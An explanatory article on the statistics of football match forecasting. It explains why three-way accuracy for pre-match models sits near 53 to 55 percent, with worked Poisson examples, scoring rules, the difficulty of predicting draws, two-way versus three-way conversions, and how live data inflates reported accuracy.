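# Why machine-learning accuracy on football match results levels off near 55 to 60 percent, and what limits prediction in sport

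## What a match forecast is and how to read its accuracy

A football match forecast gives the probabilities, before kick-off, of a home win, a draw and an away win. These add up to 100 percent, for example 50 percent home, 25 percent draw and 25 percent away. The result is normally the score after 90 minutes plus stoppage time, so a knockout tie won on penalties counts as a draw. Statisticians have published models that produce such forecasts since the early 1980s, and bookmakers publish their own forecasts as odds. Over about the past fifteen years, many researchers have turned to machine learning, in which a program learns from thousands of past matches how facts known beforehand relate to results.

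Most studies report accuracy, which is the share of matches in which the outcome given the highest probability was the one that occurred. When all three outcomes are included, this is three-way accuracy. Bunker, Yeung and Fujii (2024) note in their review of the field, *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction*, that some researchers drop drawn matches or merge them with another outcome. This gives two-way accuracy, which is naturally higher and not comparable with three-way accuracy.

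### Base rates and the floor

A forecaster's accuracy means little until it is compared with what someone who knew nothing about the teams would get. Home wins, draws and away wins are not equally common, so the benchmark is not simply the 33 percent expected from random guessing. Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, counted 7,220 matches over nineteen seasons of Serie A, the top Italian league, from 2007–08 to 2025–26. The home side won 44.1 percent of them, 26.2 percent were draws and the away side won 29.8 percent. These frequencies are called base rates, and *During and after COVID-19* (2024) gives similar ones for Germany's top division, with 45.5, 24.3 and 30.2 percent over 2,446 matches. Nolan, Barreto-Souza and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian bivariate conditional Poisson regression for goal dependence*, cover 1,140 matches from three English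 Premier League seasons, with roughly 500 home wins, 240 draws and 400 away wins, though clubs played most of one season in empty stadiums.

Someone who knew only the Serie A base rates would pick the home side every time and be right in 44.1 percent of matches over the whole period. The baseline for a model is a little lower, because researchers test models on later matches than the ones they learned from, and home advantage has been shrinking. Home sides won 47.5 percent of Serie A matches between 2007 and 2013 but only 40.2 percent between 2023 and 2026. Pitcan's base-rate forecaster, which used only the outcome frequencies of earlier matches, was right in 40.6 percent of the 2,660 test matches from 2019–20 to 2025–26. A model's accuracy in those seasons should be compared with that figure. In a 2018 study, Pitcan had compared an accuracy of 53.0 percent with 33 percent, an apparent gain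 of twenty points. Pitcan later estimated that about seven of those points were not a real gain.

A forecast of one third for each outcome has no single highest probability, so its accuracy depends on how the researcher breaks the tie. In Pitcan's results it scores 40.6 percent, the same as the base-rate forecaster, as it would if the tie were broken in favour of a home win. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026), a test of large language models on the 2026 World Cup, divides the credit among tied outcomes, so the same forecast would score one third.

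### One match worked through

Base rates describe the average match. To forecast a particular one, a common method starts from the number of goals each side would average if the two could play the same fixture many times over. These are the teams' expected goals. (The match statistic of the same name, often written xG, is something else: it rates the chances a team had in a match.) The Poisson distribution then turns each average into a probability for every number of goals. If a side averages μ goals, the probability that it scores exactly k is

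μ^k · e^(−μ) / k!

The formula holds for events that arrive independently at a steady rate, and goals come fairly close to that. *Football goal distributions and extremal statistics* reports that the scores of 13,000 matches in the English top division closely fit either the Poisson distribution or the negative binomial, which is slightly broader.

Take a match with expected goals of 1.5 for the home side and 1.2 for the away side. This is an ordinary fixture. Shelopugin and Sirotkin (2026), in *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide*, put the average match at 2.69 goals, and in the Premier League season of 2018–19 home sides averaged 1.57 and away sides 1.25. The formula gives the home side a 22.3 percent chance of not scoring and a 33.5 percent chance of scoring once. For the away side the same two figures are 30.1 and 36.1 percent. If the two sides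 score independently, multiplying gives the probability of each exact score, so 1–1 comes to 0.335 × 0.361, or 12.1 percent. The scores up to 3–3 cover about 90 percent of the possibilities:

| Home goals | Away 0 | Away 1 | Away 2 | Away 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 10.1% | 12.1% | 7.3% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 9.1% | 5.4% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 1.1% |

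The cells below the diagonal are home wins, those on it are draws and those above it are away wins. Adding up the probabilities of all scores, including those outside the table, gives 44.1 percent for a home win, 25.5 percent for a draw and 30.4 percent for an away win. The best pick is therefore a home win, which will be right 44 percent of the time. If 1.5 and 1.2 are the true averages, no forecaster can improve on that figure, because the only thing left unknown is how many goals each side happens to score on the day. Lopsided fixtures are easier to predict. With expected goals of 2.2 against 0.7, for example, the home side has a 72 percent chance of winning. Accuracy over a season is an average across both kinds of fixture, so the mix of fixtures limits the accuracy that even someone who knows every true probability can expect.

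The pick has to come from the three totals, not from the most likely score. In the table, the most likely score is 1–1, although a draw is the least likely of the three outcomes. *From Score Matrices to Football-Aware Match-State Simulation* (2026) reports results for both methods on the same 150 Premier League matches. One goal model was right 80 times (53.3 percent) when the pick came from the three totals and 48 times (32.0 percent) when it came from the most likely score.

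Treating the two teams' goals as independent is a simplification. A team that leads tends to defend, and Nolan and colleagues found a negative correlation between home and away goals. The independent model also puts too little probability on scores such as 0–0 and 1–1. These flaws hardly affect the probabilities of a home win, draw or away win. When Shelopugin and Sirotkin applied the standard correction to about 311,000 club matches, their error measure fell from 0.5839 to 0.5836.

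### Scoring the probabilities

Accuracy depends only on which result was picked, so a correct home-win pick counts the same whether its forecast probability was 38 percent or 90 percent. Forecasters use scoring rules to judge the probabilities. Three are common in football, and a lower score is better in all of them.

The Brier score is the sum of the squared gaps between each outcome's probability and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the other two). A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 2, and a forecast of one third for each outcome scores 0.667. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A forecast of one third for each outcome scores 1.10. Log loss has no upper limit, and a forecast that gives zero probability to the outcome that occurs has an infinite loss. The ranked probability score (RPS) puts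 the outcomes in the order home win, draw, away win and uses cumulative probabilities. It compares the probability of a home win, and then the probability of a home win or a draw, with what happened (1 or 0 each time), and is half the sum of the two squared gaps.

If the home side wins the worked match, the Brier score is 0.559² + 0.255² + 0.304², or 0.47. Log loss is −ln 0.441, or 0.82, and RPS is (0.559² + 0.304²)/2, or 0.20. The same forecast under each result looks like this:

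| Result | Pick | Brier score | Log loss | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | right | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Draw | wrong | 0.84 | 1.37 | 0.14 |
| Away win | wrong | 0.74 | 1.19 | 0.34 |

A draw gives this forecast its worst Brier score but its best RPS, because RPS treats a draw as close to both a home win and an away win, and the forecast spreads its probability fairly evenly on either side of the draw. Constantinou and Fenton, in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules*, argue that a scoring rule should treat draws this way, because a draw is one goal away from either a narrow home win or a narrow away win. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, disagrees and prefers the logarithmic score, which identified a perfect set of forecasts faster than the other two rules in simulations. The choice matters less than this disagreement might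 suggest. All three rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster who states the true probabilities gets the best score on average, so given enough matches, none of them will score a wrong forecast better than a perfect one. They can still rank two imperfect forecasts differently.

Published scores can be compared directly only if they use the same formula. Wheatcroft uses base-2 logarithms and does not halve the RPS, which changes the home win's log loss from 0.82 to 1.18 and its RPS from 0.20 to 0.40. Shelopugin and Sirotkin average a separate yes-or-no log loss for each of the three outcomes, which changes the 0.82 to 0.49. Their score of 0.584 is therefore not evidence of better forecasts than the 0.986 that Pitcan reports for a goal model in Serie A.

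Two forecasters can have the same accuracy and very different probabilities. Constantinou and Fenton give two forecasts for one match, 80–10–10 and 50–25–25 percent for a home win, draw and away win. Both pick the home side. If it wins, the bold forecast has a Brier score of 0.06 and the cautious one 0.375, where lower is better. If both forecasters gave the same probabilities for a hundred such matches, and the home side won 50, drew 25 and lost 25, each would be right 50 percent of the time. But the bold forecaster would average 0.76, against 0.625 for the cautious one, and would do worse than someone who gave each outcome a one-third chance. If the home side instead won 80, drew 10 and lost 10, each would be right 80 percent of the time, and the bold forecaster would score better, 0.34 against 0.475. Wheatcroft points out that a single match cannot show which of two forecasts was better,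 because the true probabilities are unknown.

In the first of those runs, the bold forecaster is poorly calibrated. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 80 percent of the outcomes given an 80 percent probability should happen. Good forecasts also need sharpness, the degree to which they move away from the base rate towards 0 or 1. Pitcan's base-rate forecaster was well calibrated but lacked sharpness. Its stated home-win probabilities missed the observed frequency by only 1.6 percentage points on average, yet its RPS of 0.2318 was barely better than the 0.2340 from giving every outcome a probability of one third. In the same matches, Pitcan's goal model reached an RPS of 0.1972 and a Brier score of 0.586, which shows roughly how narrow the useful range of these scores is.

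### How much an accuracy can wobble

Any accuracy comes from a finite number of matches, and luck moves it. The standard error of an accuracy p measured over n matches is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

and about 95 percent of the time the measured figure will lie within two standard errors of the long-run one. For an accuracy near 53 percent, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points over 100 matches, 2.6 over 380 (a full season in a league of twenty clubs) and 1.0 over 2,660 (seven such seasons). A model that is right in 53 percent of one season's matches may thus have a long-run accuracy of 48 or 58 percent.

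Many published rankings of methods fail this check. Pitcan's 2018 study compared several classifiers on 218 matches and found accuracies from 47.2 to 53.0 percent. That spread is less than two standard errors, since the standard error for 218 matches is 3.4 points, and Pitcan now says the results don't support ranking the classifiers. If two models are tested on separate sets of matches, telling 53 percent accuracy from 54 percent would take around 20,000 matches per model, or more than fifty seasons of one league. Testing both models on the same matches helps, because only the matches on which their picks differ affect the comparison.

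### The usual range

According to Bunker and colleagues, most three-way studies report between 45 and 55 percent. They treat claims of 80 or 90 percent as a possible sign that the researchers used later matches to predict earlier ones. Recent results are near the top of the usual range. *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation* (2026), which rates teams from their past results, has an accuracy of 52.3 percent. *Player-Team Heterogeneous Interaction Graph Transformer for Soccer Outcome Prediction* (2025) uses a far more elaborate model, a neural network that represents how individual players and teams interact, and averages 52.2 percent. Pitcan's goal model got 53.4 percent, and the bookmakers' final odds before kick-off were only slightly more accurate on the same matches. Pitcan had nine more seasons of data and a sounder method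 than the 2018 study, and was 0.4 percentage points more accurate.

Models therefore beat the base rate by about a dozen percentage points, and their accuracy levels off at about the same point whatever their inputs. Some reported figures are well above the mid fifties. The seven language models that Schröder and colleagues tested on the 2026 World Cup were right in about 60 to 64 percent of matches. But the tournament had only 104 matches, and the 95 percent interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, one of the two most accurate models, runs from 54 to 73 percent. Luck could explain some of the difference from the league figures. Any remaining difference must come from the fixtures, the information the forecaster had, or the method used to count correct forecasts.

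## Two outcomes or three, and why draws are hardly ever predicted

The number of outcomes is the simplest choice behind a reported accuracy, and it has one of the largest effects. With the same forecasts, a model that is right in about 55 percent of matches when draws are included is right in about 74 percent when they are left out. This is because about a quarter of matches are drawn and forecasters hardly ever pick a draw. Bunker and colleagues note that the betting odds almost always make a win for one side the most likely outcome. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models at the 2026 World Cup and found that they also picked too few draws, between 8 and 14 each, when 27 occurred.

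### When a draw is the likeliest result

The probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win add up to 100 percent, so the most likely result always has a chance of at least 33.3 percent. A draw can therefore be the best pick only if its chance reaches a third, but the average chance of a draw in Serie A is 26.2 percent.

The chance of a draw is highest when the teams are equal. Suppose two equal sides average 2.7 goals a match between them, or 1.35 each, which is close to the overall average. If they score independently, the chance that both score exactly k goals is the square of the Poisson probability, so

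P(draw) = Σ (μ^k · e^(−μ) / k!)², with μ = 1.35 and k = 0, 1, 2, …

This gives 6.7 percent for 0–0, 12.2 for 1–1, 5.6 for 2–2 and 1.3 for all higher draws, or 25.8 percent in total. The other 74.2 percent splits evenly into 37.1 percent for each side. A draw is thus 11 points behind either win even when the teams are perfectly matched. Fewer goals make draws likelier:

| Expected total goals, equal teams | Draw | Each side to win |
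|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 22.3% | 38.9% |
| 2.7 | 25.8% | 37.1% |
| 2.0 | 30.9% | 34.6% |
| 1.76 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1.5 | 36.7% | 31.6% |

Between equal teams, a draw is the most likely result only when expected total goals fall below about 1.76, roughly a third less than in an average match. Any difference between the teams lowers that threshold. If the home side is expected to score 1.0 goals and the away side 0.76, the total is still 1.76, but a home win is more likely than a draw, at 40 percent to 33 percent.

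The independent model predicts too few low-scoring draws. The standard correction, as Pitcan applies it, multiplies the probability of 0–0 by 1 − λμρ and that of 1–1 by 1 − ρ, where λ and μ are the two sides' expected goals and ρ is a number fitted to past scores. When ρ is negative, both draws become more likely, and the added probability is taken from 1–0 and 0–1. With ρ at −0.1, for instance, the chance of a draw between equal teams expected to score 2.7 goals in total rises from 25.8 to 28.3 percent. The total below which a draw is the most likely result between equal teams rises from 1.76 to about 2.0 goals, which is still unusually low for a fixture.

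Models that leave out goals and work with results directly reach the same point by another route. One family, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each team a strength π and lets team i beat team j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j) when the match isn't drawn. *Modeling outcomes of soccer matches* (2018) describes two ways to add draws to it. In the first, which Davidson proposed in 1970, an extra parameter δ sets how common draws are:

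P(draw) = δ√(π_i π_j) / (π_i + π_j + δ√(π_i π_j))

For equal teams this reduces to δ / (2 + δ), its highest value, which equals one third only when δ is 1. If equal teams draw 25.8 percent of their matches, δ is 0.70 and the model will never pick a draw. The second way treats a draw as a middle band between losing and winning on a single scale. In its usual form, the chance of a draw again peaks when the teams are equal, so the model never picks a draw if that peak is below one third.

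Forecasters who pick the most likely exact score have the opposite problem and predict too many draws. The University of Reading's *Another 1-1 draw* (2018) reports that 11 percent of all matches on a large results website ended 1–1. The forecasting model it describes predicted that score very often, each time with a probability of about 11 percent.

### Converting between two-way and three-way accuracy

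A forecaster who never picks a draw gives up 26.2 percent of Serie A matches before they start. Calling every other match correctly would give a three-way accuracy of 73.8 percent. More generally, if d is the share of draws,

three-way accuracy = (1 − d) × two-way accuracy

where two-way accuracy covers only the matches that someone won. Being right in 74 percent of those gives 0.738 × 0.74, or about 55 percent overall. The formula is exact when both figures come from the same picks on the same matches and none of the picks is a draw.

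Published pairs of figures mostly fit this pattern. Bunker and Susnjak (2022) review several in *The Application of Machine Learning Techniques for Predicting Match Results*. The clearest pair comes from a neural network that Huang and Chang applied to the 64 matches of the 2006 World Cup. It was 62.5 percent accurate on three outcomes and 76.9 percent accurate on two. Both figures correspond to 40 correct picks, out of 64 matches for three outcomes and 52 for two.

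Odachowski and Grekow, whose study is in the same review, predicted results from movements in betting odds over the ten hours before a match. They built a set of 372 home wins, 372 draws and 372 away wins. Their best accuracy was about 46 percent on three outcomes and 70.3 percent without draws. The share of draws in the sample is enough to explain this 24-point drop, even if draws did not confuse the classifiers. A third of the matches were draws, so a model with 70.3 percent two-way accuracy that never picked a draw would score 46.9 percent on all three outcomes. Neither of the study's accuracy figures applies to a real season, which has fewer draws and more home wins.

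More recently, Baratela, Xavier and colleagues (2024) predicted only wins and losses in *Predicting soccer matches with complex networks and machine learning*. Their inputs were averages over each team's previous five matches, including measures of how players passed to one another. They started with 1,941 matches from five leagues and two international tournaments, then removed the draws, leaving 1,470. In an appendix they put the draws back and retrained the same three kinds of model. The table compares their results, and those of two studies in Bunker and Susnjak's review, with the conversion. The draw share for Danisik and colleagues, who tested a neural network, is assumed to match Serie A's.

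| Study and model | Two-way accuracy | Share of draws | Three-way, by formula | Three-way, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odachowski and Grekow | 70.3% | 33.3% | 46.9% | 46% |
| Danisik and colleagues | 70.2% | 26.2% | 51.8% | 52.5% |
| Baratela and colleagues, random forest | 71.4% | 24.3% | 54.1% | 55.0% |
| Baratela and colleagues, logistic regression | 69.4% | 24.3% | 52.6% | 49.3% |
| Baratela and colleagues, boosted trees | 66.2% | 24.3% | 50.1% | 55.7% |

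The last two rows are off by three and six points, in opposite directions. The models were trained separately and tested on sets of roughly 440 and 580 matches, so each accuracy has a standard error of about two points. The boosted trees came last of the three methods without draws and first with them, so neither column is a good basis for ranking the methods.

### Why leaving out draws flatters a model

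Dropping draws removes matches that a model was certain to get wrong. It also removes more close matches than lopsided ones, so the remaining matches are easier to predict on average. This second effect is much smaller than the first.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 matches, half are between equal teams expected to score 1.35 goals each, and half are between a stronger team expected to score 2.2 goals and a weaker one expected to score 0.7. A forecaster who knows these numbers gets 185 of the even matches and 359 of the uneven ones right, for a three-way accuracy of 54.4 percent. There are 218 draws, 129 of them in the even matches. Removing the draws leaves the same 544 correct picks in 782 matches, which raises accuracy to 69.6 percent. It also reduces the share of even matches from 50 to 47 percent. If that share had stayed at 50 percent, two-way accuracy would have been 68.7 percent,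 so the easier mix of matches accounts for only about one of the 15 percentage points gained.

Removing draws also raises the baseline. Always picking the home side is right in 44.1 percent of all Serie A matches, but in about 60 percent of those that weren't drawn. A two-way accuracy of 74 percent is therefore 14 points above its baseline, and the equivalent three-way accuracy of 55 percent is 11 points above its baseline. Comparing the two-way figure with a coin toss makes the gain look like 24 points. Baratela and colleagues used random guessing as their benchmark, so their highest figure, 80 percent for the English league, needs to be compared with the home-win baseline and converted to three outcomes. At their overall share of draws, it converts to about 61 percent. It also comes from a single season of 380 matches, and the test set was only part of what remained after they removed the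 draws.

Merging draws with another outcome, for example by asking only whether the away side will win, can give high accuracy to models that have learned nothing. In Pitcan's 2018 study, four classifiers scored between 45.9 and 72.9 percent on that question. Only 60 of the 218 test matches were away wins, so answering "no" every time would have scored 72.5 percent. Similarly, a draw detector that never predicts a draw is right in 73.8 percent of Serie A matches.

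### Making a model pick more draws

Models may neglect draws because they are the rarest of the three results, which leaves fewer examples to learn from. The usual remedies are to repeat drawn matches in the training data (oversampling) or penalise errors on them more heavily (class weights). Both make the model behave as if draws were more common than they are.

If training gives the three outcomes equal weight, a model that fits the data well divides each outcome's true probability by its base rate, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. With Serie A base rates, an ordinary fixture with probabilities of 44.1 percent home, 25.5 draw and 30.4 away becomes 33.4, 32.5 and 34.1 percent. The pick switches from a home win to an away win, which will be right 30.4 percent of the time instead of 44.1. In lower-scoring fixtures, the pick switches to a draw. The new probabilities are also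 no longer calibrated, so they need correcting before they are used as probabilities.

*Player-Team Heterogeneous Interaction Graph Transformer for Soccer Outcome Prediction* shows how far balancing gets in practice. Its training used weighted sampling to even out the outcomes, and its results give the share of each outcome that six methods identified:

| Method | Home wins found | Draws found | Away wins found |
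|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 53.5% | 37.7% | 46.0% |
| Recurrent network | 58.0% | 33.0% | 46.0% |
| Graph of players | 58.5% | 26.1% | 51.7% |
| Graph of teams | 58.5% | 9.8% | 58.3% |
| Transformer adapted from online games | 57.3% | 24.5% | 57.1% |
| The paper's graph transformer | 58.0% | 24.5% | 68.3% |

Draws were the hardest outcome for every method to predict. The simple network correctly predicted the most draws but had the lowest overall accuracy of the six methods, 46.8 percent. Catching more draws isn't evidence of skill by itself, because a forecaster who predicted a draw for every match would catch them all. Judging skill also requires the share of draw predictions that were right, which the paper doesn't report. The graph of teams caught the fewest draws and was barely more accurate overall than the simple network, so avoiding draws doesn't guarantee accuracy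 either.

The same paper has a more direct test of this trade-off. Its graph transformer produces a number between 0 and 1, trained on targets of 0 for an away win, 0.5 for a draw and 1 for a home win, and numbers within a middle band count as draws. With a band from 2/5 to 3/5, the model correctly predicted 27.5 percent of draws and was right in 50.4 percent of all matches. Widening the band to between 1/3 and 2/3 raised the share of draws correctly predicted to 32.5 percent, but lowered the share of home wins from 55.3 to 52.3 percent and overall accuracy to 48.8 percent. A version that treated the outcomes as three unrelated categories correctly predicted only 17.5 percent of draws but was right in 51.2 percent of all matches. With about 390 matches in the test set, these differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but they are in the direction the probabilities imply. When evenly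 matched teams play and the average is 2.7 goals per match, predicting a draw instead of a home win gains 26 correct draws per hundred matches and loses 37 correct home wins.

A separate model for draws has the same limitation. It might first estimate the chance of a draw and then, if there is no draw, the chance of each side winning. Multiplying these out gives a probability for each of the three outcomes, and a draw is still the best pick only if its probability is the largest. Someone who needs to find draws, perhaps because a missed draw matters more than a missed home win, can instead pick a draw whenever its probability passes a lower threshold, such as 28 percent. This adds draw picks without changing the probabilities, so their calibration is unaffected.

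### Forecasting draws without picking them

A model that never picks a draw can still forecast the right number of them, because its draw probabilities over a season add up to an expected total. *Stochastic modelling of football matches* (2023) cites earlier work on 462 matches, of which 129 were draws. The expected total was 113 under a model with independent Poisson goals and 126 under one that allowed the two teams' goals to be related. The independent model's shortfall of 16 draws is a little under two standard errors, so chance could explain part of it. In the paper's own 2,611 matches, 27.42 percent were draws, and the average draw probability under its best-fitting version was 27.48 percent.

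Forecasts taken from betting odds can also get the total number of draws wrong. Odds tend to overstate the chances of outsiders, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias, and some methods of converting odds into probabilities correct for it. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) compared expected and actual draws at five bookmakers and found that such methods underestimated draws. The suggested reason is that the bias is weaker for draws, so a uniform correction lowers their probabilities too much.

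Predicting how many matches will be drawn is much easier than predicting which ones. In Pitcan's test seasons, the draw probabilities from the closing odds differed from the observed frequencies by 0.95 percentage points on average, and those from the goal model by 1.5. The base-rate forecaster, which ignored the teams, was off by only 1.0.

The closeness of the teams and the expected number of goals both affect the chance of a draw. Hvattum (2017), in *Ordinal versus nominal regression models and the problem of correctly predicting draws*, argues that ordered regression, a popular type of model, does not use all of this information. It places the outcomes on one scale, and each input shifts the forecast towards one end or the other. It therefore cannot properly represent an input that makes a draw more likely and both wins less likely, such as two very defensive teams. Multinomial regression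 can, because it allows each input to affect each outcome differently. But when Hvattum compared the two, this limitation of ordered regression had no substantial effect on predictive accuracy.

Better estimates of the chance of a draw may not improve accuracy. Suppose half of a set of matches between equal teams have 2.0 expected goals in total and the other half have 3.5. One forecaster can tell the two kinds apart and gives draws a 30.9 or a 22.3 percent chance, while another gives them 26.6 percent every time. Neither ever picks a draw, so if both always pick the home side, their accuracy is identical at 36.7 percent. The first forecaster has the better expected Brier score, 0.657 against 0.660, but it would take about 1,700 such matches for that gain to reach two standard errors. Their ranked probability scores are even closer, 0.2319 against 0.2324, because this measure compares cumulative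 probabilities, which move only half as far as the draw probability. Researchers testing whether a model can tell which matches are more likely to be drawn should therefore use the Brier score or log loss, on several seasons of matches.

Knowing more about the chance of a draw improves accuracy only when it shows that a draw is more likely than either team's win. When two equal teams are expected to score 1.5 goals in total, predicting a draw is right 36.7 percent of the time, compared with 31.6 percent for picking one of the teams to win. If as many as one match in twenty were like that, and a forecaster could identify every one beforehand, three-way accuracy over a season would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point.

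## Information from before the match and from during it

Researchers use the word "prediction" for four different things, and the accuracies they report for them are not comparable. A pre-match forecast uses only information from before kick-off. A live forecast also uses events up to some point in the match, such as the half-time score. A post-match classifier infers the result from statistics of the finished match, such as shots and distance run. The fourth is a supposed pre-match forecast that mistakenly includes information from the match itself or from later matches, an error called leakage. Accuracy for true pre-match forecasts is usually in the low to mid fifties. The other three can reach much higher figures without any better knowledge of the teams.

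The way to tell them apart is to ask when each input became available. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Deployability of machine-learning prediction models in elite and high-level team sports*, applied this test to 80 reports. They set apart the models that need statistics from the complete match, and drew no conclusions from them about forecasting. Common football inputs sort as follows:

| Input | Available from |
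|---|---|
| Ratings based on earlier results, squad market value | Days before the match |
| Starting line-ups | About an hour before kick-off |
| Bookmakers' closing odds | Kick-off |
| Score and red cards so far | The minute of the forecast |
| Shots, possession and distance run in the match | Full time |
| A five-match average that includes the match itself | Full time |

A model can't predict a result until its latest input is available. If it uses twenty inputs from before kick-off and one from full time, it can't forecast the result because it can't be run until the match is over. An input's name often doesn't show which matches the data came from. "Shots on target" may mean an average over earlier matches, as in the study by Baratela and colleagues, or the count from the match being predicted.

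### What a half-time lead is worth

In the worked match with expected goals of 1.5 and 1.2, the home side has a 44.1 percent chance of winning at kick-off. Suppose it leads 1–0 at half-time. If goals arrive at a steady rate, half of the expected goals are still to come, 0.75 for the home side and 0.60 for the away side. The home side now wins the match unless the away side outscores it in the second half. With X and Y as the home and away goals after half-time,

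P(home win) = P(X > Y) + P(X = Y) = 0.351 + 0.390 = 0.741

The chance of a draw is 19.3 percent and that of an away win 6.6 percent.

The home side's chance of winning has risen by 30 percentage points, although the estimate of the two teams' strength has not changed. Most of the rise comes from the goal, since a home side that started the match 1–0 up would win 69.6 percent of the time. The other 4.5 points come from halving the time its opponents have left to reply.

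The same calculation works for any minute and any score. Averaging over all the scores that could have arisen by a given minute shows how often the most likely result would turn out to be right:

| Minute | Home win, if the home side leads 1–0 | Draw, if the scores are level | Average accuracy of the best pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick-off | – | 25.5% | 44% |
| 30 | 71.8% | 32.6% | 56% |
| 45 | 74.1% | 39.0% | 62% |
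| 60 | 78.1% | 49.2% | 72% |
| 75 | 85.5% | 67.0% | 83% |

A forecaster who learned nothing from the match except the score would be right 62 percent of the time at half-time and 83 percent with fifteen minutes left. Live forecasts also sometimes pick a draw, which pre-match forecasts almost never do. If this match is level at half-time, a draw is the most likely result, at 39 percent against 35 for a home win. Reports of a live model's accuracy should therefore state the minute of the forecast and compare the model with a baseline that starts from the current score and applies the pre-match expectation to the time remaining.

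### Whether the first half helps to forecast the second

The calculation assumes that the first half reveals nothing new about the teams. In the worked match, the home side therefore has a 35.1 percent chance of outscoring the visitors in the second half, whether it is 1–0 up or 3–0 down at half-time. This may seem implausible, because a team that is 3–0 down is presumably playing worse than usual.

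Klemp, Wunderlich and Memmert (2021), in *In-play forecasting in football using event and positional data*, tested the assumption. They forecast the result of the second half alone, as if it had started at 0–0, so that a half-time lead could help only if it showed which side would do better from then on. Their main dataset had 31,912 matches from ten seasons in ten European leagues. They fitted their models on five of the seasons and tested them on the 16,068 matches of the other five, using the RPS (lower is better):

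| Information used to forecast the second half | RPS |
|---|---|
| None (one third for each outcome) | 0.2207 |
| Base rates | 0.2171 |
| Half-time goal difference | 0.2161 |
| Pre-match odds | 0.1992 |
| Pre-match odds and half-time goal difference | 0.1990 |

The half-time goal difference was barely more useful than the base rates for predicting the rest of the match. The pre-match odds improved on the base rates by about eighteen times as much. Adding the goal difference to the odds lowered the RPS by only 0.0002, a change that chance could easily produce (p = 0.29). The goals so far therefore add almost nothing to a forecast of the remaining play once the forecaster has the pre-match odds. They still matter a great deal for the final result, but only because they count towards it.

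Goals are rare, so other measures might give a better picture of how a team is playing. Klemp and colleagues examined 50 matches from the 2014–15 season of the Bundesliga, the top German league, using 77,671 recorded events and the positions of every player and the ball, recorded 25 times a second. They calculated 18 indicators, including passes, running distance and the share of the pitch each team controlled. For each indicator, they correlated the first-half difference between the two teams with four quantities. The last column below uses only the part of each indicator, and of second-half goals, that was not expected from the pre-match odds.

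| First-half difference in | Team strength, from the odds | First-half goals | Second-half goals | Second-half goals, allowing for strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Shots | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Passes | 0.37 | −0.05 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Ball possession | 0.23 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Clearances | −0.15 | 0.34 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

None of the 18 indicators had a statistically significant correlation in the last column. This is much weaker evidence than the result for goals, because with 50 matches a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. If the true correlation for passes is 0.19, it would take over 200 matches to have a good chance of detecting it. Passing and possession may well provide a little information that the odds don't.

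Later work has found small effects at best. Lang, Wimmer and colleagues (2025) used 102 German matches to predict whether a team would score in the next three minutes. Their best combination of indicators was the number of opponents a team had outplayed with passes and the number of tackles it had won, both over the previous five minutes. It scored about 0.06 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Goals already scored were among the least useful of their 28 indicators. The models did not include pre-match team strength, so part of this small gain may come from better teams attacking and scoring more throughout the match. *A big data analysis of Twitter data during premier league matches* compared models that used live Twitter data with pre-match odds. Over 6,868 five-minute intervals, the models failed to beat the odds at forecasting whether a goal would be scored in the next interval.

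### What live models add

Models that forecast the final result during play can be accurate and well calibrated because they use the current score and the time played. *Who Will Win It?* (2019) describes a model that uses eight variables to update the probabilities of a win, draw and loss during the match. Trained on four seasons of the major European competitions, it produced well-calibrated probabilities. Methods that work for live forecasts in other sports gave poor estimates for football.

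*Goal or Miss?* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used 1,820 matches from the Chinese Super League. It divided each match into 200 short frames, in which a team scores either one goal or none. A regression model estimates each team's chance of scoring per frame from its pre-match record and recent events in the match, such as passes, shots and corners. The program simulates the remaining frames 10,000 times and counts the results. In the worked match, 100 frames would remain at half-time, and a home side expected to score 0.75 goals in them would have a 0.75 percent chance of scoring in each.

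This method did better than a classifier that predicts the result directly and a Poisson model, especially for draws and in the final moments. All three were live models, so the comparison shows which best turns the state of a match into probabilities, but not how much data on passes and corners improves a forecast that already uses the score, the time left and the pre-match expectation. Evidence from Klemp and colleagues suggests that the improvement is small.

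One simple check on any live model is that a side's chance of winning a level match should shrink towards zero as time runs out. A side that averages 1.5 goals a match has about a 1.7 percent chance of scoring in any one minute. Yet in *Real-time forecasting within soccer matches through a Bayesian lens* (2023), the model's estimate of Bolton Wanderers' chance of winning rose suddenly near the end of a match against West Bromwich Albion that was still 0–0 after 90 minutes. The paper calls this rise peculiar.

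### High accuracies from finished matches

Several recent studies report accuracies well above the mid fifties with models that use statistics from the match itself. The abstract of a paper by Bendiaf, Khelifi and colleagues (2025) gives an accuracy of 0.8342 for a neural network on English Premier League results, but the paper's results table lists that network's accuracy as 0.67 and its area under the curve (AUC) as 0.83. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher probability of, say, an away win to a randomly chosen match that ended in one than to a randomly chosen match that didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, however many outcomes there are.

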